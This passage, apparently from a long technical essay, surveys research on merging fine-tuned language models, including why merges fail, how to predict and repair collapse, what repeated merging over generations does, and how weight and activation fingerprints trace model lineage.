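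*One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) also links failed merges to differences in representations. It found that models fine-tuned to translate different language pairs mostly used the same neurons, but their upper layers represented the output in incompatible ways. Merging worked better when the models translated into the same language, though the merged model still performed worse than the individual fine-tuned models.

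Cao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation too, but their introduction misstates it. Let Δ² be the largest average squared distance between the hidden states of any two parents. The distortion of a merge is the average squared distance between its hidden states and those of the parent it resembles least. According to the introduction, no weighted average of the parents can have a distortion below

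Δ² · d / (2(d + 1)),

where d is the number of values in a hidden state. For a language model, d is in the thousands, so this is almost Δ²/2.

The theorem later in the paper instead states that some weighted average has a distortion no greater than this amount. The formula comes from Jung's theorem. If no two points in a set are more than Δ apart, the set fits inside a ball whose squared radius is at most Δ² · d/(2(d + 1)). The squared radius reaches this bound when d + 1 points are all Δ apart.

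Two parents can always be merged with less distortion than the supposed minimum of Δ²/2. If their hidden states are Δ = 2 units apart, the midpoint is 1 unit from each, so the distortion, measured as squared distance, is 1. This is Δ²/4, half the supposed minimum. For N parents, the worst case is Δ²(N − 1)/(2N), which is Δ²/3 for three parents and 7Δ²/16 for eight.

The theorem's real lower limit is Δ²/4, because if two points are Δ apart, any other point is at least Δ/2 from one of them. A merged model therefore can't closely copy both parents if their hidden states are far apart. The upper limit also assumes that averaging the weights averages the hidden states, which may not be true even if loss is low along the line between the two models. Neither limit shows how many answers will be wrong, since two models can have different hidden states and still give the same answers.

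### When the parents have learned different rules

Suppose Wren learned to write dates with the month first in contracts training and with the day first in Spanish training. If an instruction doesn't indicate which order to use, a merged model can't follow both habits. Gilestro argues that merges fail because of conflicts like this one.

In one experiment, two language models learned to sort lists when the prompt didn't give a direction, one in ascending order and the other in descending order. Merging them after full training on these conflicting rules produced a model that scored between 2% and 16% on these questions in three runs, while each parent scored 23% to 25%. Models that had learned unrelated skills with the same amount of training merged without harm.

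Gilestro then tested whether the damage from merging was predictable. The test used 39 pairs of specialists, three trained under each of 13 conditions. Some pairs learned contradictory rules, others shared training questions without conflict, and others trained for longer on different tasks. Before merging, both parents in each pair answered the same set of questions. The merge penalty was the accuracy lost by using the merged model instead of giving each task to the parent trained for it.

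The penalty tended to be larger when the parents disagreed more often. The rank correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that ordering the pairs by disagreement also ordered them exactly by penalty. It fell to between 0.35 and 0.40 when Gilestro predicted each condition from the others. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but it is far from a reliable predictor of the penalty for any single pair.

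Gilestro had expected confident disagreement to work better, because disagreement can be harmless when one parent doesn't know the answer. Counting only cases where both parents were confident raised the correlation to 0.46, which is no real improvement.

The similarity in direction between the parents' weight changes did not help predict whether a merge would work. In an early version of the experiment it had looked like the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60, but only because pairs with conflicting rules had also trained on the same questions. When Gilestro added pairs that shared questions but had no conflict, the correlation fell to 0.03. Other studies of merging could contain the same mistake. No single difference between predictors was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't prove that disagreement is the best predictor.

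If the reversed code for "follows" caused the WNLI results, they would fit Gilestro's account. The reversed code would also explain why the last hidden layer was informative, since a model's choice between "0" and "1" should be visible there.

### Specialists that train for too long

Fine-tuning a model for longer can make it better at its own task but worse to merge. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and language models for 2 to 2,048 steps and merged them at each length. On seven language tasks, the fine-tuned models' average accuracy rose from 78.2% after 256 steps to 81.9% after 2,048, while the accuracy of the merged models fell by at least 2.4 points with every merging method except plain averaging. Merged LoRA adapters usually lost more accuracy. With TIES, their accuracy fell from its peak by 9.9 points on the language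 tasks and more than 16 on the image tasks.

Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to memorization. In the image models, the hardest tenth of the training examples accounted for more than half of the loss remaining after the first 100 steps, so later training mostly went toward fitting those examples. To measure memorization, they trained models with and without particular examples and compared the models' confidence in the right answers for those examples. The difference grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048 steps for hard examples, but never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones.

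The merged models mostly forgot the same hard examples. The hardest 30% of the training examples made up more than half of those that a specialist had classified correctly but the merged model got wrong. But removing hard examples from the training data made the merges worse, so the specialists needed to learn something from them.

Merging worked better when the specialist models were trained for less time. Horoi and colleagues ended training on each language task once accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, after 485 steps on average. These specialists were as good as those trained for 2,048 steps, and merging them with task arithmetic gave 75.0% accuracy instead of 70.1%.

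Kozodoi and colleagues agree only in part. When they trained their Qwen 3.5 specialists five times as long as was best for each alone, merging by plain averaging lost a mean of 14 to 23 points, and as much as 45 on mathematics. But TIES improved with extra training, peaking 2.5 to 8.7 points above its score at the usual stopping point. They suggest that TIES filters out the small or conflicting changes that overtraining adds. They also note that they used larger models than Horoi and colleagues, and adapters of rank 16 instead of 8.

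Gilestro's puzzle specialists merged better after twelve passes through the data than after one, with accuracy on the parents' tasks rising from 76% to 95%. Nobody has yet explained all these results together. Horoi and colleagues recommend that developers who expect others to merge a model publish an earlier checkpoint alongside the final one, so people can try both.

### Predicting collapse from the weights

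Measures of weight conflict did badly in the experiments by Cao and colleagues and by Gilestro, but they may work for a more drastic kind of failure. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) studied merges they call destructive. A merge is destructive if its average score on six tests is more than 10 points below the base model's, or if it becomes extremely poor at predicting ordinary text.

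Their score depends on how much the task vectors vary from one specialist to another:

score = c · √(I/K),

where K is the number of specialists, I is the variance of their changes at each weight, averaged over the weights, and c is the share of the average task vector that the merge adds to the base. By default c is 1/K, so a merge of two specialists adds only half of their average change.

In the three-weight version of Wren, the two task vectors were (+0.4, 0, −0.2) and (0, +0.6, +0.4). For two models, the variance at each weight is the square of half the difference between their values, which gives 0.04, 0.09 and 0.09, or 0.073 on average. The score is 0.5 × √(0.073/2), or about 0.096. The full method first shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest, a step omitted here. Lee and colleagues set the danger threshold at 0.0019. The toy model scores far above it because its weight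 changes are much larger than those in real models.

They applied the score to 22 merges from four model families. It flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. They also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them and got 12 right. Predicting "harmless" every time would have got nine right.

Both mistakes were merges that passed the check and then lost about 30 points. One combined mathematics and finance models. The other combined a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with its instruction-tuned version. These two coding models had changed in nearly the same way from the general Qwen base, so their disagreement score was low. But the merge added only half of their shared change, which put the merged model roughly midway between the base and the coding models. That midpoint is probably in a region of high loss between them, which a measure of disagreement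 can't detect.

Four of the five destructive merges that the score correctly predicted included a Qwen2.5 coding model. The fifth combined two models that Lee and colleagues had trained, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens of training each, merging them did no harm. The team then trained both for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each model improved in its own field, but the merged model fell 20.3 points below the base model. This is good evidence that large weight changes can ruin a merge, although most of the public examples come from one family of coding models.

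The score can work where other weight measures fail because it reflects both the size of the changes and how much they disagree. Lee and colleagues found that measures of size alone separated the two groups of merges very well, while measures of conflicting signs tended to predict the wrong group. Size may have varied less among the specialists in the other two studies. Those studies also measured how much of each specialist's skill the merge kept, whereas here a merge counts as harmless if it stays near its base, even if it loses most of what both specialists learned.

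### What the repair restores

For merges that the score flags, Lee and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM. It averages the task vectors, sets every change smaller than a cutoff to zero, and reduces the remaining changes by the cutoff. The cutoff for a layer with n weights is √(2I · ln n), so it is higher where the specialists vary more. When they merged Qwen2.5 7B mathematics and coding models, the results were:

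| | Average of six tests | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.0 | 62.8 |
| Plain merge | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Plain merge, every change shrunk equally | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| PRISM | 67.8 | 65.9 |

PRISM left a change from the base model only 2.2% as long as the plain merge's. When Lee and colleagues shrank the plain merge's whole change to the same length, without selecting any weights, the resulting model did as well as PRISM on the six tests (third row). This suggests that most of PRISM's improvement over the plain merge came from staying close to the base.

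PRISM solved about five more of the 164 HumanEval coding problems than the base model did, but it scored 30.2% on MATH-500, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist. The repair prevents a severe failure, but it does not produce a model with both specialists' skills.

### What to check before merging

The hobbyist who makes Wren-Duo should first check the parents' lineage or a fingerprint to confirm that they share a base model, because directly averaging separately pretrained models would probably fail.

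The next step is to compute each task vector and the score from Lee and colleagues, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a seven-billion-weight model. A high score is a good reason to stop or to add less of the change. A low score is only weak evidence that the merge is safe, because two destructive merges also scored low and the score was not designed to detect the loss of a particular skill.

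The hobbyist should then give both parents the same few hundred questions, covering contracts, Spanish and general use. They can count how often the parents disagree and read the disagreements where both are confident. Although confidence did not improve Gilestro's predictions, these cases are the most likely to reveal conflicting rules, such as two date formats or two ways of writing "yes". Retraining one parent to use the other's format may be easier than repairing the merged model.

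If the parents look compatible, the hobbyist should try several methods and mixing weights. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) found that no single method was always best for adding languages to instruction-tuned models. Simple linear merging did best for most combinations of language and task, but worst for Basque. With task arithmetic, the models typically collapsed once the weight on the model for the added language reached about 1.5. In Gilestro's experiments on hard puzzles, generating many candidate merges and keeping the one that scored best on held-out questions beat a fixed blend in every run. The candidates should include the unmerged parents, because the option to decline a merge also prevented collapse when Gilestro repeated merging over six generations.

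The tests should compare each candidate with both specialists on their own subjects and with Wren-Instruct on everything else. Safety needs a separate test. One of Kozodoi and colleagues' five specialists had learned to refuse harmful requests. When they merged the 4B specialists trained for the usual length, the plain average refused 25.5% of such requests and the TIES merge refused 53.5%. With specialists trained five times as long, the plain average refused only 6%. A merge that chose specialists by their effect on accuracy refused only 7%, perhaps because that rule can leave out the safety specialist.

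## What happens when merging is repeated over generations

Another hobbyist could average Wren-Duo with a coding model, and someone else could average the result with a model that writes medical notes. Each merge might look harmless when tested but still weaken what Wren-Contracts learned a little more.

### How fast a change fades

In the three-weight Wren, averaging cut the contracts change to the first weight from +0.4 to +0.2. Averaging the result with a coding model that also lacks the change leaves +0.1, and another such merge leaves +0.05. The surviving share is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, or 1/2ᵏ after k merges. If someone averages N models at once and only one has the change, 1/N of it survives.

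Gilestro compares this to Fleeming Jenkin's 1867 objection to Darwin. Jenkin argued that if offspring were an average of their parents, a rare useful trait would halve at every cross and disappear before natural selection could spread it. Biologists later showed that the argument fails if the trait keeps arising. Retraining can likewise renew a skill that merging dilutes. Suppose practice on contracts after each merge restores half of what is missing. The surviving share then settles into a cycle, falling to one third at each merge and returning to two thirds after practice.

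The halving also depends on each new partner lacking the change. If three models merge only with one another, and each contributes equally, the average amount of the contracts change across the three stays at one third of the original, because averaging spreads the change among them without removing any of it.

The order of merging matters when models arrive one at a time. *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global Singular Subspace Separation* (2026) defines continual merging as merging in which each step can use only the previous merged model and the new one. If each step averages the two equally, then after ten models the last contributes half of the result and the first contributes 1/512. Equal shares for all ten require counting the arrivals and giving the tenth a weight of only 1/10. *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging* (2026) points out that existing methods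 leave this balance between old and new to the merging rule, so users may never have chosen it.

Gilestro also analyzed models that learn from their parents' pooled outputs instead of inheriting their averaged weights. With N parents, the new model is up to N times more likely to have a parent that retains a given rare fact, but the fact's share of the pooled text is N times smaller. For very rare facts, these effects cancel, and the new model does no better than if it had learned from one random parent. Pooling is safer for more common facts. The result applies to merged weights only by analogy, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their outputs.

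### Why abilities do not shrink in step

A model that keeps half of a weight change doesn't necessarily keep half of the skill. Suppose Wren-Instruct scores the right clause 1 point below a wrong one, and contracts training raises the right clause's score by 4 points, putting it 3 points ahead. If each merge halves the weight change and the scores move in proportion to the weights, the right clause is 1 point ahead after the first merge, tied after the second, and half a point behind after the third. The model would still choose the right clause after the first merge, but it would choose the wrong one after the third.

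Merging reduces damage in the same way. In one of Gilestro's experiments, two small image networks started from the same trained network, and each then trained on only some of the classes and forgot the others. Each scored about 50% alone, but averaging them produced a network that scored 95.5%, even after the two had trained apart for 6.4 times as long as the original network. Averaging halved whatever had caused the forgetting, and the remaining half was evidently too weak to stop the merged network from recognizing the lost classes.

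A merge can therefore weaken a recent skill, repair an old one, or do both. The arithmetic gives the size of the surviving change, but finding out what the model can do requires testing it.

### Merge histories that level off

The longest records of repeated merging come from hobbyists. Hu and colleagues studied the ancestry of YamshadowExperiment28-7B, a descendant of Mistral-7B that ranked among the best merged models on a public leaderboard. They used the descriptions that developers publish with their models to trace two branches, one with 14 successive merges and the other with 12.

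Both branches improved and then levelled off. On the longer one, the average over six standard tests rose from 73.6 after the first merge to 76.3 after the eighth, although one merge lowered it by nearly two points. The last six merges added less than 0.6 in total. On the other branch, the average rose from 72.3 to 76.5 over nine merges, and the last three added less than 0.4.

To explain the plateau, Hu and colleagues measured how alike the merged models were. They take each model's task vector, δ, measured from the original pretrained model, and define "model kinship" as the similarity of these changes. For two models,

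r = sim(δ₁, δ₂),

and for n models it is the average over all pairs,

r = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ sim(δᵢ, δⱼ), summed over i < j.

They tried three versions of sim: the Pearson correlation, the cosine of the angle between the changes, and the straight-line distance. A cosine of 1 means two models changed in the same direction, and 0 means their changes were perpendicular.

Merging alone raises kinship. In the three-weight example, measured from Wren-Instruct, the cosine between Wren-Contracts and Wren-Spanish is −0.25. Their plain average has a cosine of 0.36 with Wren-Contracts and 0.82 with Wren-Spanish, because the average combines both models' changes. As hobbyists keep merging the best models with one another's descendants, the candidates become closely related. In the last six merges on the longer branch, the Pearson kinship was between 0.93 and 0.99.

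Across a wider sample of published merges, Hu and colleagues compared kinship with the "merge gain", the merged model's average score minus the mean of its parents' scores:

| Measure of kinship | Correlation with gain | Correlation with size of gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.50 (p = 0.063) | −0.59 (p = 0.023) |
| Cosine | −0.45 (p = 0.098) | −0.66 (p = 0.008) |
| Distance | 0.46 (p = 0.091) | 0.67 (p = 0.007) |

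Merging closely related models tended to produce smaller gains and losses, but relatedness poorly predicted whether a merge would help. The smaller changes are partly to be expected, because merging two identical models gives the same model back. The sample was also small. The paper lists 37 merges, but its p-values match a sample of about 15. With 15 merges, a correlation of −0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.81 to 0.02.

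Hu and colleagues then tested whether less related partners could restart progress. Starting with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, they repeatedly merged the best models using SLERP. The average score over three tests reached 68.72 in the second generation and then stopped rising. In another run, they added one merge per generation between the best model and the candidate least related to it, and the average reached 69.13 by the fifth generation. Merging random pairs gave an average of 68.55.

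The improvement of 0.41 points is slight. The kinship run tried nearly twice as many merged models, and Hu and colleagues chose the winners on the same tests that they report. The final model was better on only one of the three tests, TruthfulQA (54.9 compared with 50.9), and slightly worse at mathematics and common-sense reasoning. With other tests and another base model, the kinship runs finished 1.1 and 0.2 points ahead.

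Merging distantly related models was risky, but the risk didn't simply grow with distance. The largest gain on either historical branch, 2.89 points, came from two models with a kinship of 0.02, while an almost unrelated pair in the experiment lost 0.6 points. The worst losses in the main experiment, about 4 points each, came from pairs with a kinship near 0.57. Hu and colleagues suggest stopping when the best models' kinship exceeds 0.9, since further merges would change little.

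These histories show that a model can have a dozen merges in its ancestry without being ruined. They can't show how often repeated merging fails, because Hu and colleagues traced the ancestors of a winning model. Hobbyists could discard bad merges and see the leaderboard scores when choosing the next pair. The two branches also share their last three merges, so they are not independent examples of a plateau.

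Another method, ColD Fusion, avoids much of the drift between partner models. Song and Zheng describe how many contributors repeatedly fine-tune one shared model on their own data and average the results. Because every contributor starts each round from the same average, their models can diverge for only one round at a time. The shared model kept improving as the process was repeated.

### Six generations of language models

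Gilestro tested what happens when models have to merge every generation while also learning new skills, which neither the hobbyists' records nor the kinship experiment shows. The test used three lines of models, all starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion weights. The six skills each came from a public dataset: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering science questions, choosing a sensible continuation, finding an answer in a passage, answering yes/no questions, and working out what a pronoun refers to.

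In every generation, each line further trained its parent's LoRA adapter on 300 examples of one new skill and 150 replayed examples of skills it had learned earlier. The lines learned the skills in rotated order, so in early generations a line's merge partners had skills it lacked. By the sixth generation, all three lines had learned every skill. After training, a line could merge its adapter with another in proportions of 50/50, 30/70 or 70/30, whichever scored best on a small validation set. The result became the parent of the next generation.

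Gilestro ran each policy three times with different random seeds. The final scores are averages over all six skills:

| Policy | Final score |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only when it beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with the line's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current line | 0.27 |
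| Always merge with another current line, replaying self-generated text | 0.31 |

For three generations, the models that always merged with another line scored about as well as those that never merged. Then their score fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.31 on these six tests, so the marking program probably rejected at least some of the answers because of their format. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the models could no longer use skills they still had. Each merge also came after that generation's training, so the final score includes damage that another round of replay might have repaired.

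Optional merging prevented the collapse but brought no lasting benefit. Lines with this option scored 0.68 early on, compared with 0.60 for lines that never merged, because merging gave them skills they had not yet trained on. The lines that never merged caught up as they worked through the same six skills. Even when Gilestro added competition by replacing the weakest line with a copy of the strongest after every generation, the early lead disappeared by the fifth generation. One model that learned all six skills alone scored 0.80, which suggests that the lines were approaching the limit of what one adapter could learn from this training.

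The lines that could refuse merges refused more of them over the generations. The share rose from 44% to 100%, at which point these lines had in effect stopped merging. Stopping after generation 2 worked just as well, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the choice of individual merges mattered.

The dilution arithmetic doesn't explain the timing of the collapse well. Partners lacked the most skills in the early generations, when merging did no harm, and the collapse came as the lines' skills became more alike. But two lines can learn the same skill through different weight changes. Averaging would then halve both changes, and the two halves might not work together.

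### What the control experiments rule out

In the main experiment, how much a partner could add, how many skills each adapter held, and how long it had trained all rose or fell with the generation number. Gilestro changed the order of the skills to separate these three factors.

In one version, all three lines began with the same skill, so partners at first had no new skills to add. The lines differed most in the third generation and were alike again by the sixth. The share of merges refused still rose over time, from 44% to 89%. Across the two schedules, with generation held constant, refusals had almost no correlation with how much new skill the partner could add (−0.07, 95% CI −0.21 to 0.09). A shortage of new skills in the partners therefore doesn't explain the rise in refusals.

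Two more schedules tested conflicting answer formats, which had damaged single merges in Gilestro's other experiments. One dataset required "yes" or "no" for a two-way choice, and another required "1" or "2". Every line learned this pair in the first two generations under one schedule and in the last two under the other. Compulsory merging collapsed both times, to 0.28 and 0.39, while the lines that never merged reached 0.80 and 0.78. When the lines learned the pair late, the collapse began in the fourth generation, before any line had learned either format.

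Gilestro concludes that conflicts determine how much damage each merge does, while something that grows over the generations determines when training can no longer repair it. The late schedule doesn't fit the first half of this account well, because its collapse began while the lines held only skills that Gilestro classed as compatible. Conflict between those two formats can't have started the collapse, and the experiment doesn't identify what did.

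Gilestro acknowledges that the effects of adapter age and the number of skills can't be separated, because every generation added both another round of training and another skill. Having a line spend some generations practising old skills could separate them, since its adapter would age without learning anything new. For the lines that had to merge, the number of past merges also rose each generation. Delaying such a line's first merge until its fifth generation would show whether the damage built up over earlier merges or came from merging old adapters.

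Gilestro wrote the paper alone and discloses that AI models wrote the code and the first draft, but the code and results are public, so others can check them. The main limits are the single small base model, the three seeds and the modest tests, with 60 questions per skill. Chance could move a score by about 2 points either way, so the first three policies in the table are effectively tied. The gap between 0.27 and 0.80 is far too large to be chance, but it might not appear in a model of Wren's size or with full fine-tuning instead of adapters.

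### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

In all three seeds, merging a line with its own ancestor worked much better than merging it with another line. The ancestor lacked the line's three most recent skills but had learned the older ones in the same way. Averaging a model with its own ancestor shrinks only what changed since the two separated, so it should preserve the older skills. Gilestro attributes the result to the shared answer formats. The ancestor's weights were probably also closer to the line's own, which by itself makes averaging safer, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

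Other researchers use the same operation to prevent forgetting. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, proposed averaging a model with its earlier checkpoint several times during training on a new task. Let θ_old be the checkpoint from before the new task. After every fraction p of the training steps, and again at the end, the method sets

θ ← β · θ_old + (1 − β) · θ,

usually with β = 0.5, and then continues training from the average. With p = 0.25 it averages four times. When the task is finished, the merged model becomes θ_old for the next one, so the developer never needs to store more than one old checkpoint.

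Kleiman and colleagues trained three language models on mathematics and then on law. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, followed by accuracy on CaseHOLD, a test about court rulings.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 42 / 21 | 38 / 19 | 60 / 26 |
| Then law, no averaging | 0 / 64 | 0 / 76 | 0 / 78 |
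| Then law, one average at the end | 0.2 / 61 | 5 / 74 | 1 / 81 |
| Then law, averaging twice | 12 / 50 | 13 / 69 | 12 / 77 |
| Then law, averaging four times | 46 / 53 | 31 / 67 | 35 / 79 |
| Then law, with 10% mathematics replay | 49 / 46 | 33 / 72 | 51 / 79 |

Averaging once at the end removed half the change from law training but recovered almost none of the lost mathematical ability. Averaging four times preserved most or all of that ability in Llama and Pythia, and more than half in Qwen. Replay did even better at mathematics in all three models.

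The dilution arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose that law training moves the weights at a steady pace in one direction. Each stretch adds a fraction p of the full change, and each average halves what has built up so far. At the end, the remaining share is

p · (1 − 2^(−1/p)).

This gives 38% for two averages, 23% for four and 10% for ten. Kleiman and colleagues measured how far Pythia's weights ended up from the mathematics checkpoint, and the distances were 39%, 27% and 12% of the distance without averaging. Repeated averaging therefore limits how far the new training moves the weights. Kleiman and colleagues show that averaging after every step would be equivalent to a standard penalty on distance from the old weights.

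Staying close to the mathematics checkpoint explains only part of the benefit of repeated averaging. Kleiman and colleagues also averaged Pythia just once, at the end, keeping only 25% of the change from law training. The resulting model was about as far from the mathematics checkpoint as the one averaged four times, but it scored 27% in mathematics and 42% in law, compared with 31% and 67%. Continued training after each average apparently let the model learn law with less damage to its mathematics.

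The method also worked on sequences of 20 image tasks, where it roughly matched replay that used 5% to 10% old data. Averaging shortly before the end of each task, then training a little more, worked better than averaging only at the end. Averaging can still slow a model's learning, however. When Pythia was trained on programming after mathematics and law, averaging four times kept its mathematics score at 39%, compared with 1% without averaging, but it solved only 5.5% of the programming problems, compared with 14% without averaging.

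Work on other models suggests that the outcome depends on how the merging is done. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey of continual learning in vision models, reports that running averages were effective at accumulating knowledge over a sequence of updates. It also describes a recursive merging method for CLIP that gained little compared with replay. *Revitalizing the Beginning* (2026) finds that starting the next stage of training from the merged model substantially affects the final result.

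These findings need not conflict with the collapse in Gilestro's experiment. Kleiman and colleagues merged each model with earlier versions of itself, while the lines that collapsed merged with other lines that had learned the skills separately. Averaging also had more to preserve in *Soup to Go*, where models trained without averaging or replay lost all their mathematics. Gilestro's lines replayed old examples throughout, and those that never merged forgot very little. Merging with an ancestor could therefore do little except dilute the newest skills, which may be why it scored 0.66 and not merging scored 0.796. Repeating the six generations without replay would show whether merging with an ancestor then scores higher than not merging.

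## The view that a model is its line of descent

Gilestro recorded every merge in the six-generation experiment, so anyone can look up which models each line came from. On one view, this kind of record is all we need to decide whether a later version is the same model as an earlier one. On this view, Wren-Duo is Wren because an unbroken chain of training and merging produced its weights from Wren's, and it would still be Wren even if it had forgotten everything Wren could do.

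### The case for descent

Descent gives a definite answer where behaviour gives only degrees. Either Wren's weights are in a model's history or they aren't.

The view also fits the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little. Nous-Hermes is an assistant fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the two models' weights. If the two weight vectors have about the same length, the difference between them is only about 2% of that length, so almost everything in the assistant's weights came from Llama 2.

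A model's descent predicts some things that its everyday answers do not. Averaging the weights of two models usually works if both were fine-tuned from the same base, but generally fails if they were pretrained separately, however similar their answers are. Fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses from their base. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that prompts meant to make a fine-tuned model misbehave work better if they were designed on its pretrained base than on an unrelated model.

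Imitations provide another argument. A competitor could train a new model on Wren's answers, a process called distillation, until the two were hard to tell apart. Most people would call the new model an imitation of Wren. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a person could not have had different parents, because a child of another couple would be someone else, however similar. By the same reasoning, a model with none of Wren's weights in its history isn't Wren, so descent is necessary for being Wren. The view discussed here is that descent is also sufficient, which is much harder to defend.

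### Family trees on Hugging Face

By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models. A year earlier, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) had studied 1.86 million of them in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They linked each model to its declared parents using the tags and descriptions that developers publish.

IBM's Granite 3.1 has a fairly small family of 147 models in five generations. The base model has 18 children. Five are fine-tuned versions, and 13 are quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 have children. Many families have this broad, shallow shape, but some lines run to nearly 40 generations. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative.

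Laufer and colleagues studied inheritance by comparing the published tags of related models. Members of one family resembled each other more than random pairs did, and close relatives generally resembled each other more than distant ones. But two siblings were usually more alike than a parent and its child. If each child inherited its parent's traits with a few random changes, we would expect the opposite, because each sibling would have changes of its own. Laufer and colleagues infer that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

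A child model's licence differed from its parent's in about 15% of 320,065 cases. Licences tended to change from restrictive to permissive, sometimes apparently against the parent's terms. The listed task changed in 23% of cases. Child models also had fewer listed languages, and their descriptions were about half as long.

These traits are what developers wrote about their models, so they are weak evidence about the models themselves. Two siblings may match because the same software filled in their descriptions. Siblings also share a tag naming their parent, and the parent lacks that tag, so the method of comparison may account for some of the resemblance. In their weights, siblings are probably closer to their parent than to each other. If their task vectors are equally long and perpendicular, the siblings are √2, or about 1.41, times as far from each other as each is from the parent.

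The family trees are also incomplete. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier study that found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. For those models, an investigator has to look for evidence of descent in the models themselves.

### Three kinds of fingerprint

The most direct method compares weights. It treats each model's weights as one long list and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

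cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

For the three-weight versions of Wren-Instruct, (1, 2, −1), and Wren-Contracts, (1.4, 2, −1.2), this gives 6.6/(2.449 × 2.720), or about 0.99. A score this high could easily arise by chance with three weights, but almost never with billions. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a quantized copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its source and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

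Heavy retraining lowers the score. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeLLaMA, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, scored 0.53 against Llama 2, still far above the scores of unrelated models. But removing whole parts of a network reduces the score to zero because the two lists no longer line up. Someone could also hide the match by shuffling the network's units.

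Other methods compare the models' internal activity. Zhang and colleagues' AttnDiff uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each attention head, it measures how the changed word alters the links between tokens and summarises the difference in three numbers. It then uses centred kernel alignment (CKA) to check whether the prompt pairs that cause similar changes in one model also do so in the other. This works even if the models have different numbers of layers. CodeLLaMA scored 0.989 against Llama 2.

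The results depend on the threshold, however. The precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report imply that a threshold of 0.25 identified all 36 derivatives of Llama 2 but also flagged 8 of 33 unrelated models. A threshold of 0.90 flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 of the derivatives.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, explain why comparing internal activity can produce false matches. They generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 values. Standard CKA scored them at 0.976, while a corrected version scored them at 0.001. But on the hidden states of seven separately pretrained models, the corrected version still scored every pair between 0.61 and 0.80. With random weights, most pairs of the same models scored between 0.31 and 0.54, so training had made the models more alike. These experiments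 did not use AttnDiff's attention measurements, but they are a good reason to treat a high CKA score as weaker evidence of descent than a high cosine between weights.

The remaining methods compare answers to chosen prompts, so the investigator doesn't need the weights of the suspected copy. ProFlingo searches for unusual prompts that trigger particular answers from the original model, then counts how often they trigger the same answers from the suspected copy. LLMMap looks for similarities in the text that models generate.

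These methods gave very different results for EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of one Japanese model and two mathematics models. Zhang and colleagues compared it with each parent:

| Method | Compares | Shisa-gamma (Japanese) | WizardMath | Abel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Weights | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AttnDiff | Internal activity | 0.973 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| LLMMap | Generated text | 0.765 | 0.834 | 0.801 |
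| ProFlingo | Answers to unusual prompts | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The cosines show that the merged model belongs to the same family as the other three, but they don't show that those three are its parents. All four models descend from Mistral-7B, and a Mistral fine-tune that wasn't used in the merge could have almost as high a cosine.

The low ProFlingo scores don't rule out descent, because Llemma scored only 0.14 against Llama 2, the model it descends from. ProFlingo's prompts depend on unusual responses that a small change in the weights can remove, so these scores are also a poor guide to how the merged model answers ordinary questions.

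### How modelDNA reaches a verdict

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool, modelDNA, on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed match. The program first reads the index at the start of each model file, which lists where every weight matrix is stored. It then samples 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each matrix. It uses each matrix's role, layer and size to choose the positions, so it samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model of Wren's size, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes in about two minutes, instead of downloading the full 15 gigabytes or so.

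It then compares the model with up to 37 base models in four ways. It calculates the cosine similarity between the two models' sampled weights and compares their smaller lists of weights, such as biases. It also checks whether the spread of the weights rises and falls in the same pattern from layer to layer. Finally, it compares the largest singular values of some matrices, which stay the same when someone shuffles the units. A statistical model combines the four results into a probability of descent.

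Several rules limit false accusations. If the program can't make one of the comparisons, it uses the average result for unrelated models, so missing data doesn't count as evidence of descent. It reports a parent only when the probability is at least 0.90, and calls anything from 0.50 to 0.90 suggestive but inconclusive. Each report includes the scores that unrelated models typically get. The program reports a contradiction only if the developer made an explicit claim about the model's parent, so a blank field never counts as one.

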